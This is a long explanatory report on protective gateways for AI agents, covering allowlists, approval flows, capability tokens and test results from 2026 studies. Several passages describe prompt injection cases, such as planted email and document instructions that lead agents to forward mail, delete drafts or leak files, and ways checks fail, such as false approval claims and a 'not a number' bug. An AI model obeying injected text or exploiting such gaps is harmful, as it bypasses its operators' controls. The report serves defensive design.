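# Protective gateways for AI systems: capability allowlists, multi-party approval and deterministic output redaction

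## What is a protective gateway, and what can it see?

A protective gateway is software that sits between an AI model and the people, tools and data the model can reach. Requests, actions and replies pass through the gateway, which can allow, change, hold or block each one. Because the rules are in the gateway, an organisation can replace the model and keep the rules. Engineers call such a gateway model-agnostic. Typical controls are a list of permitted actions, a requirement that one or more people approve a high-stakes action before it runs, and a fixed procedure that removes or replaces sensitive parts of a text before delivery.

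These gateways became a practical concern once companies began letting models take actions as well as write text. In November 2026 Google announced that AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over several steps, will have to use approved interfaces to reach Gmail, Google Drive and its other Workspace services. Google will start enforcing this on 1 February 2027. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) quotes two Google executives, who wrote that policy checks, data boundaries and human confirmation "have to live in the request path". Warnings in the model's instructions and later reviews of the logs are both outside that path.

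### How text becomes an action

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot move money or open a file itself; the agent program around it does that. According to Google Cloud's documentation for agents, the agent sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, which are functions the agent can run. The model may respond with a tool call, which is an instruction to run one of these functions with particular arguments. The agent runs the function and sends the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model has enough information to answer.

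Many agents discover and call their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so one gateway can read the calls of many different agents. In *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, Google's tutorial for its own product, Agent Gateway, the gateway parses each MCP request and checks its contents against written conditions.

Take an invented shop whose customer-support assistant has four tools.

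| Tool | What it does | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| find_order | Reads one order from the shop's database | Order number |
| issue_refund | Sends money back to the customer | Order number, amount |
| send_email | Sends a message to any address | Recipient, text |
| export_customers | Copies the whole customer list to a file | Where to save the file |

The shop lets refunds of up to $100 run automatically. Refunds above $100 and up to $1,000 need one approver, and larger refunds need two.

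Google published a similar set-up in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes the sample returns agent, which a customer with a $149 order tells to refund $10,000. Instructing the model never to refund more than the value of the order is weak protection, because manipulative text can override the instruction and a model update can change how the model responds. The sample therefore puts the limit in code outside the model.

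### One request, three positions

Suppose a customer writes that order 4471, a kettle, arrived broken, and asks for the $89 back.

In front of the model, the gateway receives the customer's message, the account the customer signed in with and any earlier turns of the conversation. It can cap the number of messages per minute, remove a card number or search for known attack patterns. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes an optional screening service, Model Armor, that inspects prompts at this point for harmful content and attempted manipulation. Fixed rules are of limited use here because there is no action to check yet and the same request can be worded in endless ways.

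The traffic between the model and the tools is far more regular. The model's first response calls find_order with the argument 4471. The gateway can read the tool's name, the argument and the agent's identity, which Google's version takes from a token sent with each request. The order record comes back the same way and should also be inspected, because its delivery note may contain text written by a stranger. The model then calls issue_refund for order 4471 with the amount 89. The call runs because the amount is below $100. If the amount were 890, the gateway would hold the call for an approver.

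A tool call crosses two connections, one between model and agent and one between agent and tool, and Agent Gateway can intercept traffic on both. It can remove a forbidden call from the model's response before the agent receives it, and it can refuse the agent's outgoing request to the tool. The first check applies to what the model proposed, and the second to what the agent program sent, including any request the model didn't propose.

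Before a reply reaches the reader, the gateway can see its text and the identity of the person who will receive it. The gateway can mask a phone number, withhold the reply or replace it with a standard text. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca et al., 2026) argues that a choice between allowing and blocking is too coarse at this point, because a long and useful answer may contain a single leaked number. Many assistants also send a reply piece by piece as the model produces it, so a gateway must either hold text back for inspection or risk cutting off a reply after part of it has gone out. Text also leaves the shop in emails sent through send_email, so any rule about sensitive text has to apply to that tool's arguments as well.

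### What never reaches the gateway

A gateway has no information about why a model proposed an action. Google Cloud gives the example of Jordan, who asks an agent to read new emails each morning and process what it can. Sasha then sends Jordan an email with instructions to forward all incoming mail to an outside address. If the agent passes that text to the model, the model may respond with a send_email call. This is called prompt injection, where text in a model's input causes it to follow instructions that neither its operator nor its user gave.

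The resulting call is in order, since it comes from a known agent with permission to send email and its arguments are well formed. It doesn't record whether Jordan or Sasha caused it, and it would look the same if the model had made a mistake or was pursuing an aim it acquired in training. A gateway can still stop the message if a rule limits recipients to the company's own addresses, because such a rule checks only the address, whatever the reason for sending.

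According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, Google said it built its older interfaces for "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". An OAuth token is a digital pass that lets a program act on a person's account. When a person clicks "send", it is reasonable to infer that they want the message sent. But an agent with the same token may send a message because of something it has just read, even if the user didn't intend it.

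A gateway also cannot see whether a statement is true. In an example from Google Cloud's guide to writing policies, a company forbids its agent to start a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. A user tells the agent that a vice-president has reviewed the brief and approved the $50,000 budget, the model copies the vice-president's address into the tool call, and the check passes. Google Cloud presents this as the compliant case, but nobody asked the vice-president. The check established only that the conversation contained a report of an approval.

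A gateway can check what the user and the model tell it only by consulting a record that neither of them can write to. In the shop, it can look up order 4471 and confirm that the kettle cost $89, but not that it arrived broken.

### The names on the market

Vendors sell this kind of software under several names and disagree on what the names mean. The oldest related product is the web application firewall, which inspects structured web traffic for known attack patterns and does not interpret natural language. "Guardrail" usually means a narrower check that keeps one application to its intended scope. Either a fixed rule or another model can do the checking, and Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists Google's Gemini model as one possible filter for prompts and responses.

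Sources also define "gateway" differently. LiteLLM's *What Is an Agent Gateway?* distinguishes three products: an AI gateway for calls to models, an MCP gateway for calls to tools, and an agent gateway for work that agents pass to one another. Palo Alto Networks' *What is an Agent Gateway?* describes the agent gateway as commonly part of a broader AI gateway. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues at the security vendor NeuralTrust propose a "generative application firewall", a single enforcement point that would combine prompt filters, guardrails and data masking. They would place it in front of the application, between the application and its model or tools, or beside each service.

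A buyer learns more from where a product sits in the system than from its name. For example, an AI gateway that chooses a model and caps spending on it may never read the amount of a refund.

### The reference monitor

The central idea is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of a panel working for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders out. The panel worried about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run their own programs, so it looked for a way to control what a program could reach while running.

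Its answer was the reference monitor. The system keeps a table with a row for every subject (a user or program) and a column for every object (a file, a device, another program). Each cell lists what that subject may do to that object, such as read it or write to it. A mechanism checks every attempted access against the table. In the shop example, the assistant is a subject, the four tools are objects, and the gateway is the mechanism.

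Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the checks, the checks are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If some program may skip the checks, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

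The panel applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which looks like a reference monitor. But the program had to call on the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had already broken into it. Anderson also doubted that such break-in exercises could prove a system safe, because when a team fails to get in, the system's security is still unknown.

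A protective gateway fits this scheme, except that it is very often a later addition, and the panel held that security has to be part of a system's design from the start. The panel did think that an existing machine could host a reasonably secure query system if the mechanism checked every reference to the database and users could only send queries. It found general programming harder to secure. An assistant with four narrow tools resembles the query system, while an agent that can run any code it writes resembles general programming, because a list of tools does not cover what a script may do. Google's returns agent writes a short Python script to calculate each refund, so Google runs those scripts in an isolated environment with no network access and a five-second limit, separately from the gateway's checks.

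Anderson also assumed reliable identification of users, physical protection of the equipment, secure communications and working hardware, none of which the scheme itself supplies. For a gateway, one might add an honest operator. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing AI models in use and found that further training can strip out safeguards inside a model, whereas controls on the platform outside it can persist, which is an advantage of placing rules in a gateway. But the review rated none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself, and whoever runs a gateway can generally switch it off. The second requirement also depends on every action passing through the gateway, and ensuring this is a separate practical problem.

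### Fixed rules and model judges

A gateway can use deterministic rules, which always give the same decision for the same input, policy and recorded state, such as the day's refunds so far. The gateway in Google's returns agent works this way, although Google calls it the "Semantic Gateway". It looks for card numbers and secrets, matches specified attack patterns and enforces transaction limits. Google recommends treating these rules as software contracts, with automated tests to confirm that they still hold after the prompt or model changes.

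Google's semantic governance policies instead use a language model to check each proposed tool call against rules that an administrator writes in plain English. The model receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools, the written rules and the proposed call. It checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. A call has to pass both checks.

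Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* gives an example of what a judge can add. A finance team uses an agent that can find and open shared files, write emails and remove drafts. The only policy in force forbids emailing quarterly results to anyone outside the company before their release. The judge allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor, as a fixed rule on recipients could also have done. Then the agent reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts. The policy doesn't mention deletions, but the judge denies the call because the user never asked for one. To block this with a fixed rule, someone would have had to think of deletions beforehand, and the rule would probably have forbidden them altogether or sent each one to a person for approval.

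One drawback is that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a probabilistic model, as Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, wrote. She advised customers to try their policies first in a mode that logs verdicts without blocking anything, and to use them alongside other controls. The feature was still in preview as of November 2026. The judge does not evaluate replies that a model streams piece by piece. It also costs money to run. The sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows 1,859 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, for a verdict on one refund. The judge's verdicts are based on the conversation, so a false statement there can count as evidence, as with the absent vice-president.

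Google's judge is nonetheless model-agnostic. It reads the formats of several providers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and applies the same policies whichever model the agent uses. A control can therefore be model-agnostic and still be unpredictable.

Google combines the two methods. Its *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan incoming content for prompt injection. It explains that no detector catches every attempt, so fixed rules then limit which web addresses the agent may contact. This division is sensible, but Google's documentation does not always follow it. One sample policy for the language-model judge allows refunds only of $80 or less, although ordinary code can compare two numbers faster, more cheaply and with the same result each time.

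The shop's thresholds are of this sort. A program compares the amount with $100 and $1,000, and the result does not depend on the model behind the gateway or on how persuasively the customer writes. Even when applied correctly, it may still be a poor rule. A gateway that checked only the amount of each call would allow any number of $99 refunds.

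## How does an allowlist decide whether an action may run?

Before allowing a refund, a gateway has to establish which agent is calling, whether that agent may issue refunds, and which limits apply, in addition to comparing the amount with $100. For AI agents, an allowlist is often closer to a short program that runs once for every tool call than to a list of names.

Uchibeke (2026) printed one such program line by line in *Before the Tool Call*. It is part of the Open Agent Passport, a specification that anyone may implement. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the reference implementation (the working software that accompanies the specification) and has tested it with a public bounty.

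### The Open Agent Passport

The passport is a file that lists one agent's capabilities, such as making a payment or reading a file, and its limits, such as a maximum of $5,000 per transaction. A registry issues and signs the passport, so the agent cannot raise its own limit without breaking the signature. Each capability also has a policy pack, a set of rules written in advance. The sample pack for refunds requires every call to state an amount, a currency and a reason code, and has a rule for each.

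When the model proposes a tool call, the agent program pauses and passes the call to a policy engine. The engine works through these questions in order:

1. Is the passport active? If not, deny.
2. Does the passport list the capability that the call needs? If not, deny.
3. Does that capability have a policy pack? If not, deny.
4. Has the registry verified the identity behind the agent to the level that the pack demands? The levels run from a self-made claim up to government identity papers and bank statements. If the level is too low, deny.
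5. Does the call meet the condition of any rule in the pack, such as an amount above the limit? If so, deny.
6. Does the passport carry a flag that requires approval? If so, escalate, which means holding the call for someone to approve.
7. If the call has got this far, allow it.

Every outcome produces a signed log entry with a reason. The rules can only compare numbers and test whether a value is in a list. They cannot loop or look anything up, so the evaluation is deterministic and always finishes. All of this depends on the agent program pausing before each call. Uchibeke states this as an assumption because the algorithm cannot guarantee it.

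As of March 2026, APort's reference implementation did not include the escalation step, so organisations that wanted a person to approve a call had to write that step themselves.

### Two refunds and an export

Suppose the shop gives its assistant a passport for reading orders, issuing refunds and sending email, with a refund limit of $100.

A $60 refund is allowed because the passport is active and lists refunds, the amount is under the limit, and the currency and reason code are on their lists. The shop's issue_refund tool takes only an order number and an amount. The software around the tool has to add the currency and reason code, because the engine denies any call it cannot evaluate.

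A $600 refund breaks the rule on amounts, so the engine denies it. The shop wanted to send this refund to an approver, but the engine checks the approval flag only after a call passes the rules. The shop could raise the limit to $1,000 and switch the flag on, but the flag covers the whole passport, so the $60 refund would then wait for an approver too.

| Call | What the shop wants | Limit $100, flag off | Limit $1,000, flag on |
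|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $60 | Run at once | Allow | Escalate |
| Refund of $600 | One approver | Deny | Escalate |
| Customer export | Never run | Deny | Deny |

So neither setting implements the shop's policy. The shop could split the work between two agents with different passports, or put the $100 threshold in its own code. The algorithm as printed has this limitation, which is probably not hard to fix, but a buyer who reads "allow, deny or escalate" in a product description might reasonably expect the $600 refund to go to a person.

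The export fails because the passport doesn't list it. Nobody had to write a rule about exports.

If the shop also wants to cap each refund at the price of the order, trusted software must fetch that price and supply it with the call, because the rules cannot look it up.

### Hiding a tool, then checking the call

An agent that uses MCP requests a list of tools before it calls one. A gateway can leave export_customers off that list, so the model never receives its description. This should reduce mistaken proposals, but it doesn't prevent a call, because the agent program may hold an older copy of the list or the model may find the tool's name in a document. The gateway therefore has to check the allowlist again when a call arrives.

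That check also has to cover the arguments in a call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three kits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are permitted. LangChain, for example, finds the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it, so an account number in the right format passes no matter who owns the account.

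Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a mock payment system. Mellafe Zuvic then put a gate called ScopeGate in front of the tool, and ScopeGate blocked the same call because the account was not on the merchant's verified list. The audit covers only default behavior. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's remote service may run checks that its public code doesn't show.

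*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns against deciding permissions once at start-up. In one of its scenarios, an organisation connects an outside scheduling component to a customer-support agent and grants it broad access. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on stored "allow" decisions, the attacker reaches account functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the gateway instead checks every call against the current policy, suspending an agent blocks its next call.

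### Allowlists against blocklists

An allowlist with default deny refuses any unlisted action, while a blocklist permits it. Suppose the shop had used a blocklist that named only export_customers, and a software update the next month added a fifth tool, which copies the whole database for backup. The blocklist would let the assistant call the new tool, because the tool didn't exist when the list was written. The allowlist would refuse the call until someone added the tool to it.

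People can also forget entries when they write an allowlist, but they tend to notice those mistakes sooner than gaps in a blocklist. If the shop forgets to list find_order, the assistant stops working and staff complain, whereas nobody may notice a failure to block the backup tool until the data has gone.

The same difference can arise inside a single rule. An early version of ScopeGate denied a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Any greater-than comparison with the special value "not a number" is false, so ScopeGate allowed a payment with that amount. Mellafe Zuvic found the fault in testing and reversed the rule. ScopeGate now requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and the ceiling, and denies everything else, including any call that causes an error in the gate.

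The Open Agent Passport denies any capability that the passport doesn't list, but within a listed capability it allows any call that no rule forbids. The sample refund pack sets a maximum refund but no minimum, so its rules wouldn't stop a refund of minus $50. Adding a minimum is easy, but a pack's author has to anticipate the need for one.

Blocklists are still useful on top of an allowlist. The shop might permit email to any customer's address but block one address it has linked to fraud. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend both an approved list of tools and versions, and deny lists as hard constraints. They specify versions because an approved tool can change in its next release, and they want organisations to verify the listed versions regularly.

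### Limits on arguments and running totals

Many useful rules restrict an action's arguments. The shop can cap the amount in issue_refund and require the recipient in send_email to match the address on the customer's account. Such a rule is only as reliable as its list of permitted values, and Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of that list may come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the assistant collected "known customer addresses" from incoming messages, a stranger could add an address to the list by sending a message.

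Limits on single calls don't prevent repeated $99 refunds. Uchibeke acknowledges this problem in the Open Agent Passport, which judges each call on its own. The sample passport lists a daily cap of $25,000, but the printed algorithm keeps no record of earlier calls. Uchibeke leaves running totals to a draft of version 1.1. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) sees the same weakness in existing policy engines generally, which decide each request independently by design.

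To enforce a cap on total refunds, the gateway must record the refunds it has already allowed, and the shop must decide which refunds to add together. If the cap is $500 per customer per day, the gateway allows one customer five refunds of $99, which total $495, and refuses a sixth. But six customers could each receive $99 under that cap, so the shop also needs a cap on the assistant's total refunds.

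The gateway also has to reserve the money before the tool runs. After four refunds the customer's total is $396. If two more calls arrive together and the gateway checks both against $396, each appears to fit under the cap, and the customer ends the day with $594 in refunds.

If a connection drops before a refund is confirmed, the agent program may send the same refund again, even if the first attempt worked. Payment systems prevent such duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended payment across retries. ScopeGate denies any call that lacks this key if the tool's policy requires one.

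### Rules about effects

A rule tied to the name issue_refund covers only that tool. If the shop later adds one tool that gives store credit and another that lowers the price of a past order, the rule won't cover them, even though both also return money to the customer. It is safer to write the rule for the effect, "returns money to a customer", and assign all three tools to it, so that they share one limit and one running total.

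The Open Agent Passport attaches its policy packs to capabilities. Uchibeke published 21 packs, for effects such as issuing a refund, exporting data and sending a message. Someone still has to assign each tool to the right capability. This is difficult for a tool that runs arbitrary code, because it has no single effect. Anderson's panel had the same difficulty with general programming.

A file deletion can affect a different location from the one its written path suggests. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a gate that let an agent delete files only within a permitted area. The gate stopped all 83 attempts to delete something outside that area. In 34 of these, the written path appeared to stay inside the area but led elsewhere, so a check on the text of the path would have allowed them. Leong describes the result as a test that the checks work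 as written, and makes no claim about how they would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

### Capability tokens

A passport describes what an agent may do in general and may stay valid for months. A capability token grants a much narrower permission. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built a system in which an agent needs a signed token before it can call a tool. Each token names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose. It also has an expiry time and a budget, which is the number of calls it covers.

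A policy engine issues the token only if the tool is in its catalogue, the agent is not in quarantine, the policy allows the declared purpose, and sensitive arguments come from an acceptable source. The agent must also have a high enough trust score, hold tokens for any earlier steps that the policy requires, and hold nothing that the policy forbids alongside the new token. When the agent presents the token, a separate gateway verifies the signature, the expiry time, the remaining budget and the agent's identity, and confirms that the call matches the action and resource in the token.

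The sample banking policy allows an agent to send money only after it has obtained a token to read the balance. The token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The shop could use the same pattern, so that the assistant needs a token for find_order before it can get one for issue_refund. If hidden text in an order's delivery note then prompts the model to propose a second refund, the assistant has already used its first refund token and must request another. The shop would still need a separate limit on the refund amount, because AgentCap's budget counts calls and its policy language has no field for a maximum sum.

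The check on a call's purpose is easier to get round than the check on an argument's source, because the model itself declares the purpose and a manipulated model can declare a permitted one. For the source check, a policy author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's task and chosen database fields, and others as untrusted, such as free text in a document. AgentCap refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in an untrusted source. In the shop, this check would stop an email to an address that appears only in a delivery note.

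On the default settings, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its score each time the engine refuses it a token. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so one refusal lowers the starting score to 0.56 and suspends payments. Each normal outcome then closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8.

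#### Delegation

An agent may pass part of its authority to another agent in the same session, and AgentCap allows that authority only to shrink. Write a for the action, r for the resource, b for the call budget, e for the expiry time and d for the number of further times an agent may pass the permission on. If the new token's values carry a prime mark, AgentCap requires:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

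If the shop's assistant holds a token for three refunds that expires at 10:00, it can give a payments agent a token for at most three refunds that expires no later than 10:00. The payments agent cannot use that token to export customer records. Because d falls at every step, the chain must end. The gateway checks every link back to the original token and rejects the call if anyone has revoked one. The inequalities compare each new token only with its parent, so when an agent creates several tokens, the calls made under them must also be counted together.

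#### Forbidden combinations

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be risky together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email outside the company could leak the records. An AgentCap policy can forbid an agent from holding both permissions in one session.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote an analyser that checks a policy for such pairs before deployment. Their customer-service example has eight capabilities, which make 28 pairs, and the policy forbids six of them. The analyser found no remaining way for an agent to hold both access to sensitive data and an outside channel. It also found that the policy mistakenly prevented any agent from ever obtaining permission to delete a customer, because it required the agent to hold another permission first but forbade holding both.

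This kind of ban would be awkward for the shop, whose assistant has to read an order and then email the customer about it. A better rule would let the assistant email only the address on the order. Where a ban does make sense, it should depend on what the agent has read as well as which tokens are still valid, because the text stays in the conversation after a token expires. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and then may not send anything outside for the rest of the session.

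AgentCap's failures in testing show how much its protection depends on how well the policy is written. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, attacks against OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 46% of cases without AgentCap and 5% with it. Some of the remaining attacks aimed only at the model's written answer, which a gate on tools does not control. In the others, the gateway applied its rules correctly, but the policy left a sensitive argument unprotected or did not label a field as untrusted.

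### The confused deputy

An agent's permission to use a tool is separate from a person's permission to cause a particular effect through it. For example, a customer, Ana, signs in to a shop and asks its assistant about order 5120, which belongs to Ben. The assistant has permission to use find_order, and the order number is valid. If the gateway checks only the agent's permission, Ana receives Ben's address.

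Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is led to use its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because the system checks only the agent's permissions, not the employee's.

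The Open Agent Passport does not close this gap by itself. It authenticates the agent's passport but not the person behind each message, as *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a rival design, points out. The shop's gateway would have to take Ana's identity from her sign-in session, not from the conversation, and compare it with the account on order 5120.

Tallam proposes a general rule that an agent acting on someone's behalf has only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of delegation. This works well for an office assistant. If a junior accountant may not approve an invoice, neither may an agent acting for that accountant. The rule works less well for the shop, because customers have no permission to issue refunds, so an agent acting for them could not issue one either. The shop has to write down what a customer is entitled to, such as a refund on their own order within 30 days,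 and check that instead.

AgentCap also needs care, because it treats the user's task as a trusted source. That is reasonable when the user is an employee. In the shop, the user is a member of the public, so an email address that Ana types into the chat should not count as trusted merely because she typed it.

A correct identity and a narrow token don't establish whether anyone with the right to decide wants a particular action. In Leong's experiment, a deputy with a valid token caused deletions inside the permitted area in 31 of 42 trials. The token established only that the agent could delete files there.

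### What the official guidance asks for

The six agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, is advisory and not legally binding. Much of it applies the principle of least privilege, giving each agent only the access its task needs. The agencies advise organisations to limit permissions to the resources, operations and times required, and to replace long-lived passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is done. A central decision point should check identity and permission for each request, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

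The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a checklist from OWASP, a community that publishes software security standards. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements, each meant to be testable by an auditor. For example, agents' identity credentials must change on a defined schedule. The requirements fall into three levels, and OWASP recommends at least the second for most systems in production, including those that deal with customers or personal data. The shop's assistant deals with both. The standard binds a company only if the company adopts it or a customer writes it into a contract, and OWASP suggests citing individual requirements when buying AI products.

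An earlier text of the standard's chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, set the objective that agents should execute only "authorized, intended, and bounded actions". An allowlist can check whether an action is authorised and bounded, but checking whether it is intended is much harder, as Leong's deletions showed.

The agencies are more cautious than most vendors. They advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. On that advice, the shop should not connect export_customers at all, rather than just deny calls to it, because a support assistant does not need the tool.

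## How well do enforced allowlists work in tests, and what do they cost?

The simplest alternative to an enforced allowlist is to write the same list into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. A gateway is worth adding only if it works better than that. Five studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether it does, and in all five the people who built the system also tested it.

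### The same list, written down or enforced

The most direct comparison is Uppala's *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026). Uppala assembled 507 tools covering real services such as Stripe and GitHub, and tagged each with a domain such as payments or analytics. The 200 test tasks tempt an agent from one domain to use a tool from another. They fall into four categories of 50: open requests for the forbidden operation, requests that only imply it, false claims of rank, and two-step requests with a harmless first step.

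Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received between 71 and 182 tools and no guidance. In the second, its instructions also named every permitted tool and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy, a gateway between the agent and the tools, removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

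| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

The written list helped Llama and Haiku a lot but Qwen only a little. This difference was not predictable from the first column, where Qwen did best. False claims of rank were the most effective category against Haiku, succeeding in 96% of cases without guidance and 22% with the written list.

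These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Uppala's set-up forced the model to choose a tool every time, so it could not refuse or ask a question. In a second experiment, Uppala let the models decide whether to call a tool and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the written list as a restraint, Haiku called no tool in 99 of the 100. The tasks were different, but this result suggests that much of Haiku's 11.5% came from the forced choice. The forced choice explains less of the rates for Llama and Qwen, which called a tool in 87 and 65 of the 100 requests. Uppala also tried only one wording of the written list, and all three models are small by current standards.

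Newer and larger models also vary in how many attacks they refuse. The test in *aiAuthZ* covered 15 models and eight attack scenarios, based on incidents from a two-week trial of live agents. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused four each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused three. One model completed only four scenarios because its provider limited the number of requests. Each scenario was run five times and counted as a failure if the model attempted the dangerous call even once, so these figures reflect worst-case rather than typical behavior.

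Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, tested rules that depend on earlier events, such as whether a supervisor has approved a request. The first version of the paper reported that compliance on customer-service tasks rose from 48% to 93%, with no violations in the enforced runs. Since compliance was below 100% even without violations, it must have meant more than their absence. A later version, which calls the system Forge, gives counts that are easier to interpret.

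In one experiment with Forge, agents assessed whether certain drugs were linked to certain health problems. They had to register with a supervisor before querying the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels. With the rule only in their instructions, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With Forge, they made none. All 15 answers were correct both with and without Forge. In another experiment, a document with planted instructions led GPT-4.1 mini to email secret files to an outsider in all five trials, despite a written instruction against it. Forge blocked the email in all five. The samples are small, but a difference of five out of five is unlikely to be due to chance.

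### What a result of zero means

Uppala's 0% follows from the proxy's design, because the model picks from a list that omits the forbidden tools. Running more tasks or changing the model would give the same figure, so it is better seen as a property of the design than as a measurement. It also depends on the tags being correct. If someone tags a refund tool as analytics, the proxy will offer it to analytics agents. The proxy compares only tags and does not check arguments such as the amount of a refund.

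The gateway in *aiAuthZ* likewise reduced the attack success rate to 0% for all 15 models. The test identified the caller as someone other than the agent's owner, and the policy denied such callers every tool the attacks needed. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that the result follows directly from this policy.

A more informative experiment in the same paper removed parts of the design. The gateway blocked all nine cases within its scope when it checked identity on every message and applied rules to arguments. With only the argument rules, in the style of the Open Agent Passport, it blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner legitimately needed. This supports the earlier point about confused deputies, although the experiment used a reconstruction of the Open Agent Passport's logic, not the original software.

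Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, tested the Open Agent Passport by inviting the public to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. A language model held the conversation, and the policy engine checked each transfer it proposed. The contest had five tiers. In the easiest, the policy allowed transfers to any recipient and set high limits, and participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). In the hardest, which had a $5,000 prize, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

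Both tiers had the gateway and differed in policy, so the fall from 74.6% to zero doesn't measure the effect of adding a gateway. In the easiest tier, the engine allowed 581 of the 586 transfers it checked, so the only real obstacle was the model, which proposed no transfer in the other 202 attempts. (Seven of the 588 successes date from a trial period before the engine was fully connected.) In the hardest tier, the engine denied every transfer that reached it. A cleaner comparison would have given the model the strict policy in writing and counted how often participants talked it into a breach, which is roughly what Uppala did.

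It is also unclear how strict the hardest tier was. Uchibeke says in one place that its policy granted no capabilities and set a limit of $0, and in another that it permitted transfers to listed recipients within set limits. If the policy granted no capabilities, a transfer could pass only through a software fault, and the 879 failed attempts show mainly that nobody found one. The result would be more impressive if the policy permitted some transfers, because the engine would have had to tell them from forbidden ones.

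Even at face value, zero successes in 879 attempts don't establish a success rate of zero. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 879 fail is (1 − p)^879. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^879 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/879) ≈ 0.0034

So the true rate could be as high as about 0.34%, or one attempt in 294. At that rate, a bank that faces a thousand attempts a day would see about three succeed.

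The attempts were probably not independent, since people tend to repeat and refine one idea. If the 879 attempts were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the upper bound would be about 3%. The calculation also applies only to attackers like these participants, who chose their own tier, mostly relied on persuasion and could not read the policy. It does not cover skilled attackers who target the software. Uchibeke acknowledges most of these weaknesses and has promised to release the contest data. Until then, the evidence comes from the company that develops the system and ran the contest.

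### Legitimate work that the rules block

A gateway that refused everything would score 0% on every attack. The useful question is how much ordinary work survives.

Uppala tested this with 140 requests that the agents were allowed to carry out. Llama completed 82.1% of them with the forbidden tools hidden, against 77.9% with the written list. Qwen completed fewer with the tools hidden, 48.6% against 60.7%. Haiku stayed below 20% in every condition, so its results are little help. The proxy never refused a permitted call, so the differences must come from how each model responded to a different list, though it is not obvious why a shorter list should have lowered Qwen's completion rate.

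Hiding tools also didn't stop models from making pointless calls. Llama called a permitted tool for 71 of the 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. In the shop, an assistant without export_customers might respond to a request for the customer list by calling find_order many times, and the allowlist would permit every call.

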